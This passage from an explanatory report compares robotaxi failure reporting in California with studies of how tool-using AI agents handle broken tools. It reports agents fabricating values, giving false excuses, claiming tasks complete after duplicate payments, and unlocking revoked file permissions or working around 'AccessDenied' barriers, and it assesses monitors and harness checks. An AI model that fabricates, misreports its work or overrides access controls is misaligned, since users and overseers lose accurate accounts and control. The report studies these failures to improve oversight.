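Comparisons between years were not much more reliable. The California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reported that test miles fell from more than 9 million to about 4.5 million in a year. The total then rose back above 9 million. Meanwhile, the share of miles driven without a safety driver rose from about 12% to nearly half. A change in the number of disengagements could reflect any of these changes in testing rather than better software.

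The reporting duty also didn't apply to vehicles operating under a deployment permit, whose reports the public might most want. According to the Assembly's paper, Waymo, which runs a large commercial robotaxi service, covered 61.5 million miles from 2023 to September 2025, with passengers aboard for just over half of them. The new rules require mileage and some failure reports after deployment. They also call for the coordinates of most failures, from which a reader can work out the type of road. But the DMV's explanation of the mileage report for test vehicles mentions a split only by permit type, so readers may still be unable to compare failures with the miles driven on each type of road.

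A bank would make the equivalent mistake if it reported how often each of its agent's tools failed without reporting how many calls each tool received. It could then lower its failure count without improving the agent, simply by moving it from mortgage disputes to questions about opening hours.

### Records from someone else

Companies supply most of the data under both the old and the new rules. Lin and colleagues do not think this makes the data invalid, because the operator often has the only full record of mileage and context. But the operator also has an interest in the result. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused the video of the incident before it showed the dragging. If those claims are right, genuine footage misled people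 because they saw only part of it.

Records from outsiders have gaps as well. Before 2026 the DMV learned about stranded driverless cars only from social media and the news. San Francisco's transport authority had records of emergency calls about them, but it believed these covered a fraction of the stops, many of which happened late at night with few witnesses. During a power cut in December 2025 the city's traffic signals went dark, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times. An overseer who knew only about the calls would have badly underestimated how often the cars stopped. The new immobilisation report records whether several cars from the same company stopped at once, which should help to reveal a shared cause.

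Police notices of noncompliance, which began in July 2026, only partly provide the independent record that auditing theory calls for, because a police officer writes the notice but the company delivers it to the DMV. The officer leaves it in the car, and the company has 72 hours from receipt to forward it, or 24 hours if the officer marked it as urgent. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and according to the Assembly's paper, it is unclear how they could check that the notice arrived. The equivalent for an agent would be an account service that logs every failed request and then emails the log to the agent's operator to forward to the auditor. Sending the record directly to the regulator or auditor would be safer and probably cheaper.

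### What happens after a bad result

Until April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders and froze at junctions in August 2023, the department thought a ban too drastic and negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet. The DMV can now limit how many cars a company operates, and where, when and in what weather. A company that wants to expand its driverless testing must also submit its system failures from the previous year, so that record informs the DMV's decision. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports penalties for blocking first responders for more than 30 minutes.

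On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and a video of it spread widely. On 11 November the DMV used its new powers to ban Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, while Waymo's service on ordinary streets continued. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the department's reason, "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", and reports Waymo's reply that the recent encounters on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions.

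The new reports might not have revealed this failure. If a deployed driverless car enters a closed road, hits nothing and drives on, there is no collision, immobilisation or driver takeover to report. The hard-braking rule covers only test vehicles. Unless a police officer writes a notice, the reports may show only the extra mileage. This is the driving equivalent of an unsignalled failure. In its public explanation, the department cited particular incidents rather than a trend in the new data.

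Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that, before the ban, Waymo paused freeway rides in May. The next month, the company told federal regulators in a recall report that its cars had entered closed work zones over a dozen times. It resumed the rides later in the year, and the incursions happened again. The detailed failure report and the repair were not enough, because nobody had established that the repair worked. The DMV now wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban. As of 18 November, it had set no date for a decision.

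## Experiments on whether agents report failures honestly

A bank that wants to know how often its agent misleads customers needs the rate of misreporting for each type of fault. Four studies from 2026 came close to measuring such rates by breaking tools on purpose and checking what the agent wrote next. Sethi and colleagues asked the agent for a single value, forced it to call a tool, and always returned an unusable result. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* used longer jobs with real files, databases and a local web server, and every job had a second route to the right answer. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) broke one tool call partway through a conversation and recorded whether the agent treated the result as a problem. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) had tools return normal-looking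 but wrong counts, then compared ways to stop agents from reporting them.

| Study | Size | Models | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sethi and colleagues | 688 questions in the main analysis | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with some conditions repeated on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | An unsupported value, or a false reason for withholding one |
| *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* | 2,100 runs with a planned fault | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 | A wrong or unsupported value in the final answer |
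| Kraishan | 1,920 trials, of which 1,694 entered the analysis | Reasoning and standard versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 | No sign that the agent treated the faulty result as a problem |
| Dip and colleagues | 36 tasks, run twice per model for each fault type | Seven open models, including Llama 4 and Gemma 3, plus GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | A wrong count |

The last column shows why the rates are hard to compare. An agent that repeats a wrong count from a faulty service has made an honest mistake, because the number came from a tool. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* grades answers against the truth, so an arithmetic error also counts as fabrication. It gives no fabrication rate for its fault-free runs, so it isn't clear how many of the fabrications it counts are ordinary mistakes.

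### Declared errors and plausible data

With the main prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded dishonestly to 14.10% of Sethi and colleagues' 688 questions, but to none of the 172 where the tool declared an error. The rule of three puts the dishonesty rate for such errors below about 1.7%, though the limit should be somewhat higher because many questions share a template. For unsignalled failures, the rate averaged 18.8%, ranging from 3.5% when the tool's response broke off before the value to 45.3% when the value read "[REDACTED]".

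The overall figure therefore depends on the benchmark's mix of faults, three quarters of which were unsignalled. If only a tenth of a bank's failures were unsignalled, the same rates would give an overall figure of about 1.9%.

The 45.3% figure may also overstate the problem. An agent counted as fabricating if it invented a balance or if it passed on the unusable text, as in "The current balance is #Zx!!". Most customers would notice that the garbled text was wrong, but they might well believe an invented $4,182.30. The paper doesn't give separate rates for the two, but it reports that agents attached a warning to a value they passed on in only one of 5,111 responses.

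Kraishan found the same pattern with other models. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with a declared error, and the rate was almost the same for timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters. When the tool returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing, the rate fell to 58.8%. That may overstate how often agents detected the wrong value, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded.

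*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* also concludes that plausible data is more dangerous than a refusal, but its rates for individual faults look very different from those of Sethi and colleagues.

| Fault | Dishonest responses, Sethi and colleagues | Fabrications, *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 0.0% | 14.7% |
| Corrupted or malformed data | 23.3% | 16.4% |
| Lost permission | 45.3% | 15.3% |
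| Truncated or partial data | 3.5% | 38.3% |

Most of the differences between the two studies come from what the agent received. For lost permissions, one study returned a success status with a redacted value. In the other, the operating system refused to open the file, and agents reported the failure honestly in 78.1% of those runs. For truncated data, one study cut the response off before the requested value, so the agent had no value to report, while the other left enough rows that the agent could still add them up.

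The result in the timeout row is probably due to the longer jobs, where an agent can recover from the timeout and still get the answer wrong. A failure record containing only "truncated" or "permission failure" would not show these differences.

### Accepting bad data on first contact

One task in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* was to report total revenue. The tool returned half the rows, and the agent answered "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The correct total was $48,750. Anyone who checked the trace would find rows that add up to 32,000, so the answer would look well supported.

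The paper uses the term "silent ingestion" for when an agent accepts faulty data the first time it receives it, without retrying or mentioning a problem, and builds its answer on that data. In 554 of the 609 runs where a fault returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication.

A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers broke the same call in the same way each time and changed only the content of the response. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, 19.8% after a valid but empty result, and 16.0% after an explicit denial. This suggests a simple fix. Tools could return an error whenever they detect that their data is incomplete. Sethi and colleagues propose this but did not test it. It wouldn't help every agent equally. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial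 data and in none with a denial, while Llama 3.1 8B fabricated in 37% and 33%.

The paper's evidence about retries is weaker. Agents that retried a visibly failing call at least three times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried it once or not at all. But runs with partial data have no visible failure to prompt a retry, so most of them fall in the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate. When the tool refused access, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

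The 38.3% figure for partial data is probably too low. The paper includes all 307 runs where this fault fired, but in 84 of them it changed nothing, for instance because the response had only one row. If every fabrication came from the runs with altered data, their rate would be about 56%.

According to the paper, the type of fault matters more than the model, but fault type explained only 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model 3.8%, which leaves most of it unexplained. Models with similar success rates can also fabricate at very different rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the right answer in 62.9% of runs and DeepSeek-V4 in 67.6%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated in 19.0% of runs and DeepSeek-V4 in 5.5%.

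Checking the state of the company's systems afterwards wouldn't reveal many of these cases either. In Kraishan's trials, agents that received a corrupted value left the environment in the expected state 60.4% of the time, close to the 63.3% agreement between two fault-free runs. If an agent only reads a wrong value, that changes what it tells the user, but the databases can still look correct.

Agents also misuse tools that work. *ToolFailBench* (Soni) tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks in fields such as medicine and finance, using tools that returned values a model would be unlikely to guess. It recorded whether agents skipped a necessary tool, ignored its result or invented an output. The best model used its tools cleanly 86.33% of the time. A log that starts only when a tool call fails would miss these errors.

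### Seeing a warning and answering anyway

Dip and colleagues tested whether agents would be honest if something told them that the data was bad. They used a catalogue of 400 records and asked how many met two or three conditions. The faulty service returned a success status and a believable number, but it had, for example, ignored one of the conditions. The response alone contains no sign of this, so the harness has to send extra queries to detect the fault.

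Suppose a laboratory has 120 blood samples and 30 of them are frozen. If $N$ is the count that the service returns, a working service must satisfy

$$N(\text{blood, frozen}) + N(\text{blood, not frozen}) = N(\text{blood})$$

Here, 30 + 90 = 120. A service that ignores the condition "frozen" returns 120 for all three queries, and the harness detects the error because 120 + 120 does not equal 120.

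With no check in place, the seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of faulty runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did best of the three GPT models on fault-free tasks, did so in 89.4%. These were honest mistakes, but the open models still gave a wrong count in 70.1% of runs when the harness warned them that the result had failed its check.

The warning had some effect. The agents' average stated confidence was 1.00 on fault-free runs and 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Some of those answers were arguably honest, since the user learned of the doubt. In another arm, a second model received the results of the extra queries and gave the agent its verdict. It flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, and in 77.4% of the flagged runs the agent reported the suspect count anyway.

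A company could produce a log full of correctly delivered warnings while most of its users received wrong numbers. To make those errors visible, the log would need to show the agent's final answer next to each warning.

### Does reasoning help?

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, agents normally wrote out their reasoning before each action. When the researchers removed this step, the share of correct answers hardly changed, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. With partial data, it rose from 38% to 52%. Writing out their reasoning apparently gave agents a chance to note that a result looked incomplete.

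Kraishan compared reasoning models with standard models from the same family and found that the reasoning models were 9.3 percentage points less likely to treat a faulty result as a problem. They were 10.4 points more likely to change their next action, but they recovered no more often. Most of the clear evidence comes from Qwen3, where the gap in recognizing faulty results as problems was 16.6 points.

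The two results can both be true, because removing an agent's reasoning step is a different change from switching to a model with different training. Kraishan also judged whether an agent noticed a problem by what it wrote after the result, so an agent that noticed but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it. Either way, a user who needs to know about the fault isn't told. Still, the trials weaken the assumption that a company can get honest failure reports by paying for the reasoning version of a model.

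### Instructions that leave room for failure

Agents may give an answer because their instructions give them no other option. Sethi and colleagues read the standard prompts of nine frameworks for building agents, and none specified what to do when a tool fails. They then tested three of the prompts unchanged. The rate of dishonest responses was 12.06% with smolagents, 13.41% with LlamaIndex and 24.67% with CrewAI, whose prompt contains the strongest demand for a final answer. The comparison is rough because the LlamaIndex and CrewAI tests used a simpler, one-turn set-up.

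The smolagents prompt contains the line "Don't give up! You're in charge of solving the task". *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), which also gave agents broken tools under this prompt, identifies that line as the only wording that might influence the agent. The line is unlikely to be the main cause, because Sethi and colleagues' own prompt doesn't include one like it and did slightly worse. Even a neutral prompt with no guidance about tool output had a rate of 10.17%.

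The best remedy in that study was an addition to the prompt. It requires the agent to write one of these lines before its answer:

```
retrieval_status: OK
retrieval_status: FAILED
```

The paper calls the addition a single sentence, though it is closer to a short paragraph. The added text tells the agent to choose FAILED when the tool did not return a usable value, and lists examples such as errors, empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text. Dishonest responses fell from 97 of the 688 (14.10%) to six (0.87%), with 92 responses improving and one getting worse.

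When two other instructions told the agent to verify the data but did not name a way to report failure, the rates were still 4.51% and 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the agent mainly needed an acceptable alternative to answering. That seems plausible, but the most effective instruction also lists most of the faults in the benchmark, so it may work partly by telling the model what to look for.

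The addition helped less with the frameworks' own prompts, cutting smolagents' rate from 12.06% to 5.81% and LlamaIndex's from 13.41% to 3.56%. CrewAI's rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on the half of the subject areas that the researchers held back for the final test.

The status line is also useful for a failure record because a simple text search can find it. At least 99.69% of the responses marked FAILED were honest. Almost half of the responses without the line contained fabrications, so those are worth reviewing too. The line covers only the retrieval, however, and a few responses correctly marked FAILED gave a false explanation below it.

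Every question in this benchmark involved a failure, so an agent that always wrote FAILED would have got a perfect score. The study therefore can't show how much good data the instruction would make an agent reject. A company could measure this by including working tools in the same test.

The instruction also depends on the agent being able to see that something is wrong. Other prompts failed where it couldn't:

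- In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, an instruction never to invent data cut fabrication after denied permissions from 15% to 6%. With partial data the rate went from 38% to 40%.
- Kraishan asked two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check each result briefly. They treated plausible wrong values as problems in 59.6% of trials, compared with 60.6% without the request.
- Dip and colleagues told agents that they could answer "cannot be determined". Without evidence of a fault, 73.3% of answers were still wrong.

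### Checks outside the agent

Another option is to have separate software check the answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* introduces a monitor that uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. After an error appears, the monitor reads each step and can send the agent corrections. Before the agent submits its final answer, ordinary code looks for the answer's main figures in the tool outputs and recalculates totals, averages and counts. A language model then checks only whether the answer addresses the original question. If the monitor finds a problem, the agent can revise its answer once.

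An earlier version only asked a language model whether the answer was a fabrication. Of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 were to correct ones. The new version raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. Some of that gain may come from a stronger model's help rather than from better checking. For Claude Haiku 4.5, fabrication fell by 6.9 points, but correct answers also fell by 5.7 points.

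The monitor was least useful against partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It was never triggered in 224 of those 324 runs because no error appeared. The final check couldn't help much either. In the revenue example, 32,000 is the correct sum of the rows the agent received.

Dip and colleagues avoid this problem by getting new evidence from the extra queries. They also compare ways for the harness to use that evidence.

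| What the harness did after a failed check | Wrong answers, average of seven open models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 32% and 87% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% | 19% and 87% |
| Warned it and allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0% and 59% |
| Withheld the count | 1.7% | 0% and 3.7% |

Blocking answers works only when the decision to block is based on good evidence. When the harness relied on a second model that had not seen the extra queries, 70.8% of answers were still wrong, compared with 6.1% when that model could see them.

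With a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong counts in only 11.3% of runs, but Terra and Luna still did so in more than half. Withholding the count reduced the rate of wrong counts to between 0.0% and 1.4% for all three models. Asking these models to run the check themselves reduced wrong answers to 4.5% on average, but their accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they mostly refused to answer.

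Outsiders can't check the GPT-5.6 results against the logs, because the runs took place on the internal platform of Genentech, a biotechnology company whose policy bars releasing them.

Withholding data also reduces the number of correct answers. When calls were faulty and data was withheld, the open models answered "cannot be determined" in 95.8% of runs, and their correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. If a quarter of calls were faulty, agents with no check would answer 90% of tasks and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. With the counts withheld, they would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. For a bank balance, avoiding wrong answers is probably worth leaving more tasks unanswered, though perhaps not for a customer with an urgent payment.

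The 1.7% also applies only to faults the check can detect. On six new types of fault, tested on the harness without a language model, wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%. An alternative harness that tried to repair the counts returned more correct answers, but it marked 49 wrong repairs as "verified", so an auditor who trusted that mark would be worse off than one who saw no mark.

Simple mistakes can cause some silent failures. Dip and colleagues sent plausible mistakes, such as a misnamed filter, to 15 public research services, and 11 of them answered at least one with a success status and the wrong data. In a test on nine live services, they changed one filter name in the agents' documentation, and agents reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs. Rejecting any filter name missing from the service's published list cut this to 21.0%.

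### Agents that restore their own access

When an agent is denied access to a file, what it does next matters as well as whether it reports the denial honestly. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* normally prevented agents from changing file permissions. Lifting that restriction raised DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers after a denied permission from 9.7% to 81.9%, because the model could now unlock the file itself. Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose only from zero to 4.2%.

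The study counts this as recovery, but if an administrator had withdrawn the permission on purpose, it would be a security breach, even if the final answer were accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats similar behaviour as a fault. In workplace tasks where the agent had just met a barrier such as an "AccessDenied" error, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards.

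### Agreement between graders

All these rates depend on a judgment about what counts as fabrication. That judgment was easiest for Dip and colleagues, because each task had one correct number. The other studies used language models as judges, which agreed much better on simple questions than on detailed ones. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

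In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, two judges sorted 216 runs into detailed categories such as retry loops, drifting from the goal and fabrication, and agreed on 67% of them (kappa 0.58). Agreement rose to 94% (kappa 0.91) when they compared final answers with the truth and chose only between correct, fabricated and honest failure. Kraishan also found higher agreement with fewer options. Kappa between the model and a human was 0.47 for a scheme with three kinds of reaction and 0.69 for a yes-or-no choice.

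False excuses are particularly hard to judge. Sethi and colleagues left 336 of their 1,024 questions out of the main analysis because answering them required something the tool was never meant to provide. On these questions, an agent that blamed the tool's limits was telling the truth, but the judge often marked it as dishonest. A human checked ten of those verdicts and disagreed with all of them. The human check covered only 30 responses in total and used one annotator, and the judge came from the same model family as the agent.

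A company that grades its own traces usually won't have the correct answers that the simpler grading relied on. It can at least tell the judge what each tool could do and keep the number of categories small.

### Developers' own tests

Several models in these studies were already old or small when the results appeared. None of the four studies tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026 as its most capable widely available model. Newer models may do better, and the best evidence for that comes from the companies that make them.

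OpenAI gave its models tasks that would normally need a web search, but made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final message failed to acknowledge this. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a test of coding tasks chosen to tempt models into dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements four times as often as GPT-6 Astra, including false reports of completed actions and tool access. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions it uses to discourage such deception. Customers can't work out how often to expect these failures from the ratios alone, since a tenfold improvement could mean a fall from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%.

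In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI repeated deception tests that it first discussed in its 2025 GPT-5 card. Repeating a test lets readers follow a trend if the test stays the same.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to invent missing inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, says that model scored 84.8% for honesty when it lacked a capability the task needed and 93.8% when the request relied on missing context. The best earlier scores were 61.8% and 80.8%, respectively. According to the summary, earlier models often wrote fake tool calls and results, as if a database had responded. A reader who saw only the model's text could mistake these for real ones, but the harness's log would contain no such calls.

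In OpenAI's search test and these tests of Claude, it was obvious that something was missing. The independent studies found the most problems when a tool returned incomplete data that looked complete. Good scores when a search tool is missing are therefore weak evidence of how the same model would handle half of a revenue table.

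## Experiments on recovery, repeated actions and lost permissions

An agent can report a failure honestly and still make it worse, for example by sending money twice before telling the customer that the payment timed out. Some researchers therefore break a tool and watch whether the agent retries, switches to another tool, asks a person or stops.

### Where the fault goes and how long it lasts

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) built a fault injector for the Model Context Protocol. The agent connects to the injector as if it were the tool server, and the injector connects to the real server as if it were the agent. For each call, the injector reads the tool's name and arguments, selects a fault or none, changes the call or the result accordingly, and logs what it did.

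The injector also controls how long a fault lasts. A permanent fault affects every matching call until someone repairs the tool, a transient fault affects one call, and an intermittent fault comes and goes. If an agent's request for an exchange rate fails because of a transient fault, a second request will work. If the fault is permanent, retrying wastes time, and the agent has to find another source or tell the user. If it is intermittent, the next call may fail even after a successful retry.

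AgentChaos alters the responses that an agent gets from its language model, whether once, on every call, on 30% of calls, or on the first three calls. This imitates an overloaded model provider rather than a broken tool, so a company that wants evidence about tool outages can't rely on this kind of test alone.

### How often agents recover

To choose a realistic mix of faults, Iannillo and colleagues collected bug reports and code discussions from 1,774 public repositories of Model Context Protocol tool servers. Using a language model to sort 57,240 discussion threads, they identified 13,824 that described a failure of a known type and duration. Of these failures, 71.2% were explicit errors and 91.3% were permanent. The researchers call the mix a stress profile because it reflects what people report, and few people report a timeout that goes away by itself.

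They then ran 25 tasks with two models and three agent frameworks. With faults, the average score for task completion fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. But 88% to 97% of runs finished, depending on the model and framework, compared with 95% to 100% without faults. An operator who monitored only whether runs finished would have seen a small drop.

How agents responded to a tool failure depended on the framework. In one, they usually switched to a different tool. In the other two, they stopped using tools more often than they retried. A few agents never used a tool at all. One of these converted units from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. Answers of this kind were almost as common in runs without faults.

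Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, gave temporary faults equal weight. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks, and each runs once without a fault and once with each of four kinds. An agent recovers if it retries after a transient fault, finds a substitute for a permanently broken tool, or stops when no substitute exists. These are the average recovery rates of nine models whose prompt warned them that tools might fail:

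| | Signalled failure | Unsignalled failure |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | 81% | 28% |
| Permanent | 38% | 18% |

The warning made a large difference to some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when there were no faults. With a signalled transient fault, it completed 49% without the warning and 75.5% with it. With an unsignalled transient fault, it completed 5.75% without the warning and 27.75% with it.

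*AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar gap. Its five agent set-ups passed about nine in ten tests where a tool failed to run properly, but fewer than half of those where the tool returned bad data. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tried to narrow the gap by adding notes to suspicious results, naming the problem and the tools that could help. This raised the success rate of four models on ToolMaze's unsignalled faults from 10.9% to 28.1%.

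Some of the failures on ToolMaze may come from the test software. Dip and colleagues reused the benchmark and found that when a model requested several tools at once, the software ran only the first but kept the whole reply in the conversation. The model then continued as if all its requests had run. They fixed this before reporting their own results, but it isn't clear how much it affected the original results.

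Small samples are another problem. Gupta tested 20 tasks and found that agents with a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while agents that also reflected on their mistakes recovered from 35 of 52. That gap could easily be due to chance. Gupta also calls rate limits the most harmful fault, with a pass rate of 93.75% against 98.75% for timeouts, but with 80 runs for each, the difference is only four runs.

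### Whether larger models cope better

Iannillo and colleagues compared the 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions of the same open model. Under faults, the larger model did not keep a larger share of its normal score than the smaller one, and it finished 91.1% of runs, compared with 95.6% for the smaller one. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate advantage or disadvantage from size.

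Zhu and colleagues did find that larger models recovered from faults slightly better. Across six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.85 percentage points in completing fault-free tasks but only 4.88 points in recovering from faults. The recovery gain may be small partly because nearly every model, large or small, failed to recover from unsignalled faults, which left little room for a trend. The models also came from different developers, so they differed in more than size.

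The project page for AgentChaos goes further, claiming that an agent's architecture determines its robustness and that the ranking is identical with four different models, but in its own results the ranking varies. MapCoder, a pipeline system, did worst with every model, losing 46 to 49 percentage points on a coding test, but the order of the other systems changed. One in which several agents debate lost the second most with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the least with GPT-5.2. A company that changes its model therefore can't assume that the same framework will still be the most robust.

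In the experiments with AgentChaos, truncated responses also did more harm than crashes, because the agents noticed crashes and retried. Retrying is a good response to a failed search, but it can be a bad one when the tool spends money.

### A payment that times out

Suppose a customer asks the bank's agent to pay a plumber $200, and the request times out. The payment may never have started, it may have gone through without the confirmation reaching the agent, or it may still be being processed. The agent gets the same timeout message in all three cases. If it does nothing, the plumber may go unpaid, and if it tries again, the customer may pay twice.

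A careful agent would check the account first and resend the payment only if it was missing. This works if the payment never started or only the confirmation was lost. But if the original payment takes 90 seconds and the agent checks after ten, it finds nothing and resends, and both payments go through.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking can't solve this problem unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. Suppose an agent always completes the job within time $T$ when the original request never ran, and a completed payment takes time $\lambda$ to appear in the account. Until the original payment appears, a slow request looks exactly like one that never ran, so the agent has to treat them the same way and resend. If the original takes effect after a delay $\delta$, a duplicate is certain whenever

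$$\delta > T + \lambda$$

With $T$ at 60 seconds and no lag in the account, a payment that takes 90 seconds will always go through twice.

Li tested nine models on six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. The six strongest models handled the lost confirmation almost perfectly, but not the other faults:

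| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the response was lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| It took effect 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

Two weaker models duplicated the action in 18% of runs even when only the response was lost. So a better model helps a great deal when checking can reveal what happened, but much less otherwise.

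Agents also didn't wait long enough. All 123 that waited at least a minute before resending a slow request caused a duplicate. Most had counted from the timeout and waited for the account to update, but they needed to wait for the payment itself. When software enforced a two-minute wait for the 90-second requests, 99% of runs avoided duplicates and completed the task. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, only 84% did, even with a one-hour wait.

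Being able to check what had happened sometimes led to more duplicate actions. Without a way to check, the strongest models asked a human operator in 87% of runs, and 13% of runs ended in a duplicate. When they could check, they usually trusted what they found, and the duplicate rate was around 30%.

Some software automatically resends failed requests before the model sees an error. Li found that this cut the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. A log of the model's own requests would not show the extra attempts. Li also found that in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that the task was complete, usually without mentioning any doubt. To find duplicates, a reviewer would have to count the payments in the billing service's own records.

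### What idempotency keys prevent

An idempotency key is a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request. If the agent sends the plumber's payment with the key "A17" and later resends it with the same key, the service pays once and returns the original result. When Li changed the simulated services to accept a key for every action that needed one, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred because the agent left the key off its first request or changed it for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1".

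How software creates the key also matters. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time interval. If the software recalculates the key for a retry in the next interval, the service will treat the retry as a new payment. If a customer wants to make two identical payments within one interval, both will have the same key and the service will make only one. A key based on a lasting identifier for each intended action avoids both problems.

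Some models also choose the wrong key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave agents a valid key and an extra one after a timeout. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra one was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra got all 40 right. Having the harness attach the key would be safer than leaving the choice to the model.

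Idempotency keys stop duplicates, but they don't establish whether the first action happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, built a system that combined keys with a ledger of the agent's actions and a reconciliation step, which queries the outside service after a crash to find out what happened. Xu then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed.

| System | Repeated actions | Other results |
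|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0 of 200 | Recovered in all 300 recovery trials |
| Each simpler system, without keys or a ledger | 117 of 200 | No comparable recovery process |
| Full system without reconciliation | None observed | Outcome unknown after all 100 crashes that followed a completed action |
| Full system without the ledger | 0 of 300 | No ledger entry for any of 170 completed actions; recovered in 200 of 300 trials |

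So a bank could avoid paying the plumber twice and still not know whether it had paid at all. Part of that uncertainty comes from the design of Xu's system, which marks the outcome as ambiguous when a request repeats an unfinished action and doesn't send the action again. Li shows that resending with the same key until the service confirms would resolve the ambiguity, as long as the service handles keys correctly. The missing ledger entries are a more basic problem for oversight, because a failure record based on that ledger would omit payments that happened.

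Because of this protection, the full system processed about a seventh as many actions in a given time as the simplest one. It also did not mark an action as complete without saved evidence, so when Xu made the evidence log fail, 75 of 100 trials stayed unresolved. These trials replayed 96 saved model responses, containing only 42 different actions, rather than running a live agent, so the results are better evidence about the software than about how agents behave.

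A key also does not enforce a spending limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes how two agents can both use permission meant for a single purchase. Their requests could have different, valid keys. To prevent this, the system needs a shared record of how much of the limit is left, accounting for requests whose outcome is still unknown.

### How the error reaches the model

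The same error can also lead to different actions depending on where it appears in the conversation. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested this with 13 open models. When a temporary error appeared in the tool's response, five of the six models in the first experiment repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers moved the error into a note attached to the user's message, the same five nearly always made the right choice.

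Changing the conversation can also make a model keep going when it should stop. Llama 3.3 70B stopped in 95% of cases after an error it couldn't fix, such as denied access. When the software deleted the failed call and added a note telling the model to inform the user, the model stopped in only 2% of cases. When the software kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message, the model stopped in every case.

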